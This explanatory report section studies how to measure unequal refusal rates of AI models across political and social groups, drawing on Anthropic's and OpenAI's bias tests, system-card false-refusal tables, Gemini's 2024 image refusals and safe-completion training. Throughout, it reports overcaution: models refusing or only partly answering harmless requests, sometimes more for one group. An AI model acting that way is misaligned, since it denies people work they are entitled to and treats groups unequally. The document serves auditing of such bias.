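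Researchers should also choose the measure in advance, because a change can narrow one gap and widen another. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) counted any reply without a valid number as a refusal. Fine-tuning models to predict survey answers greatly reduced or eliminated these refusals. Accuracy gaps between subgroups shrank, but gaps in the size of the errors tended to grow.

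A model may word its refusals differently after training. If the judge or keyword list used to identify refusals misses the new wording, the results would show an improvement that never happened. Haq and Saldías checked their classifier by having people review 42 replies from each combination of model, topic and predicted label. Reviewing a sample like this for each group, before and after training, would show whether the judge's errors had changed.

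Finally, the experiment needs a control model trained with the same amount of unrelated data, as in the study by Dixon and colleagues. Each version should be trained several times, and some groups and templates should be left out of the training data. If both gaps also narrow for those groups, and neither false nor missed refusals rise for any group, the model has learned more than a list of group names.

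## Developers' own tests for unequal refusals and what changed after them

Developers can run a before-and-after test more easily than anyone else, because they can retrain a model or change a filter and keep everything else the same. Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political bias in late 2025, and Anthropic also publishes refusal rates for harmless requests. All these tests measure refusals directly, but the companies mostly report one average across all groups.

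### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released it while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI".

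Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The grader separately counted refusals, in which the tested model declined to help or to discuss the topic.

Anthropic reports one refusal rate for both sides combined, so the gap between them is unknown, but the results limit how large it can be. If a model refuses 5% of all prompts and all the refusals are on one side, that side's refusal rate is 10% and the other's is zero, a gap of 10 points. The even-handedness results also limit the gap, because a pair should fail that test if the model refuses only one of the two requests. If 95% of pairs pass, at most 5% can contribute to a gap.

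The table applies both limits to three models from the 2025 test and two later ones. The later results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

| Model | Refusal rate | Even-handed pairs | Largest gap allowed by refusal rate | Largest gap allowed by even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 94% | 6 points | 6 points |
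| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | 95% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9% | 66% | 18 points | 34 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 10.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.1% | 98.3% | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |

The second limit holds only if the grader detects every one-sided refusal. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5, used as the grader, sometimes passed a pair even though one answer was a soft refusal, polite and neutral but not engaging with the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which graded the main results, may make this mistake less often.

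It would be better to calculate the gap directly from the pairs:

refusal gap = (pairs with only the right-leaning request refused − pairs with only the left-leaning request refused) / all pairs

Suppose a model refuses only the right-leaning request in 50 of the 1,350 pairs, only the left-leaning one in 20, and both in another 20. The gap is 30 / 1,350, or 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points if the pairs are independent. The overall refusal rate of 4.1% would not show this gap. Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders could do this calculation for any model they can access.

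Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) that told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. That may have put GPT-5, which scored 89%, at a disadvantage, though Gemini had the highest score, 97%. Having Claude grade itself seems to matter less, since GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between two people doing a similar task.

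Anthropic's test covers mainly American politics and uses only single short prompts. Some prompts imitate how people with different leanings might ask for help, but a model can also react to an explicit description of the user. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' persona study, Claude Haiku 5.5's refusal rate was 9 points higher for conservative personas than for liberal ones. A low overall refusal rate on Anthropic's test does not rule out such a gap.

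### OpenAI's political bias score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The five questions on a topic often differ in substance as well as slant, so they are not matched prompts. On immigration, the charged liberal question is why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one is why it doesn't use the military to secure the border.

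GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. It checked for five problems: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering an issue one-sidedly, and refusing. A refusal counted only if the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, gave no valid reason for it. This criterion fits the definition of a false refusal, but if a rule itself led to more refusals for one side, the grader would not count them.

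OpenAI describes political refusals as rare but gives no rate for them, either overall or by side. It reports that charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones. That measure of bias combines all five problems, so the difference could come entirely from models echoing the user's language rather than from unequal refusals.

The test may also be too small to detect a modest refusal gap. With 100 questions per version and a refusal rate of around 3%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

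OpenAI also applied the grader to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### Refusal rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety and abilities. Anthropic's September 2026 card reports how often the model refused harmless prompts about sensitive subjects and how often it gave harmful answers to prompts that break Anthropic's rules. Anthropic ran the tests through its API, which other companies use to build on the model, and on its own chatbot site, claude.ai, which adds a system prompt.

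| Model | False refusals, API | False refusals, claude.ai | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The card has separate results for a few subjects, such as suicide and elections, but none by language, target group or user group. Anthropic has since released a newer model, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

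Fable 5.1's refusal rate of 0% on the API rules out a gap on those prompts, but it suggests that the prompts are too easy to reveal one. The 0.34% rate on claude.ai is low but compatible with a gap. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts and all the refusals were in one language, that language would have a rate of 2.4%. A group that appeared in 1% of the prompts could have a rate as high as 34%. Both extremes are unlikely but consistent with the average.

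Users may also see more refusals than Anthropic measured, because it tested the model without the extra safeguards used with the released version. The company acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless requests.

The card's closest result to a refusal gap between social groups comes from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. On questions with enough information to identify the right person, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. Its bias score was −0.91%, compared with −1.84% for Mythos 5, where zero means no bias. This is a case of a model withholding an answer because of the group involved, although declining to name someone in a quiz is not the same as refusing a request, and the card combines age, race, gender and other attributes into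 one score.

### Gemini's refusals to draw people

Google publicly explained a failure of this kind in February 2024, three weeks after it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users had complained about inaccurate and offensive pictures of people. Raghavan (2024) named two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts altogether.

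Only the second cause concerns refusals. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that picture, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group. He did not name the groups Gemini had refused to show, give refusal rates, or identify the training stage or filter that had made the model more cautious "over time".

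Google immediately stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. This removed any refusal gap between groups because Gemini now refused requests for images of every group. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. In a staff note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming. Without published refusal rates from before the pause, outsiders have no baseline for judging whether these changes narrowed a gap.

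### Partial answers in place of refusals

OpenAI changed how its models refuse requests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the request seemed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes training based on the safety of the answer instead. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details (called a safe completion), or decline with a reason and suggest alternatives.

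During reinforcement learning, two reward models each score an answer from 0 to 1, and

reward = helpfulness × safety

A flat refusal is safe but gets a low reward because it hardly helps the user. Rewarding answers this way could reduce false refusals for every group and still leave a difference in how helpful the answers are. In the following invented example, users make the same harmless request about two groups, and the safety model wrongly gives full answers about group B a lower score.

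| Response | Helpfulness | Safety, group A | Reward, group A | Safety, group B | Reward, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model learns to answer questions about group A fully and questions about group B only partially. An audit that counts only refusals would find none for either group.

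The same thing can happen across many requests. Suppose an older model refuses 10 of 100 harmless requests about group A and 20 of 100 about group B, and answers the rest in full. Its replacement refuses 2 requests about each group but gives partial answers to 8 about A and 18 about B. The refusal gap has fallen from 10 points to zero, and people asking about group B are better off than before, since a partial answer is usually more useful than none. But the gap in full answers is still 10 points.

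OpenAI's helpfulness scale could reveal such a difference. It runs from 1 for a reply of no value, such as a flat refusal, to 4 for a full answer, with 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative. The difference would be clear from the share of each group's answers at each level, but hard to see in the averages, which in the example are 3.86 for group A and 3.76 for group B.

OpenAI's results give good reason to expect more partial answers. The company tested its two experimental models, which differed only in safety training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than a point on a four-point scale, as cautions and alternatives replaced flat refusals. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained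 model more helpful 30% of the time, and rated the two about equally safe. OpenAI breaks down its main results by the user's apparent intent and by type of harm, including hate, but not by target group.

The missing ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study are a real example of a gap hidden in this way, though they have no known link to safe-completion training.

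### Whether a gap has fallen after an audit

None of the internal or external audits of refusals by social group described so far led to a documented reduction in the gap it found. The improvements developers report are mostly in overall refusal rates, and most came with a new model.

Political refusals on Anthropic's test fell from 5.1% in Mythos 5 to 2.1% in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also reports more even-handed treatment of requests for political humour and persuasion. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and it did better on all five problems, including refusals. Both developers replaced the whole model, so these comparisons can't show whether a correction prompted by the test caused the improvement. Neither company reports refusals for each political side before and after the change of model.

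Anthropic's comparison of claude.ai with the API is closer to a controlled one, since the model is the same and mainly the system prompt differs. Fable 5.1 gave fewer harmful answers on claude.ai (0.47%) than on the API (5.33%), but made a few more false refusals. Running matched prompts about different groups in both settings would show whether the system prompt affects some groups more than others.

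Developers can also reduce refusals by changing a filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026 by loosening the model's biology safeguards. The aim was to block fewer harmless requests while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could help someone cause harm. The model already existed, so the drop came from the new filter, but the figure covers refusals on a topic rather than refusals affecting a social group.

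Even a large cut like this could leave groups unequal. If a filter blocked 1% of harmless requests about one group and 3% about another, an 85% cut for both would lower the rates to 0.15% and 0.45%. The gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.3, but the filter would still block harmless requests about the second group three times as often.

The closest documented success is still the reduced bias around identity terms in later versions of Perspective, which is a toxicity classifier, not a chatbot.
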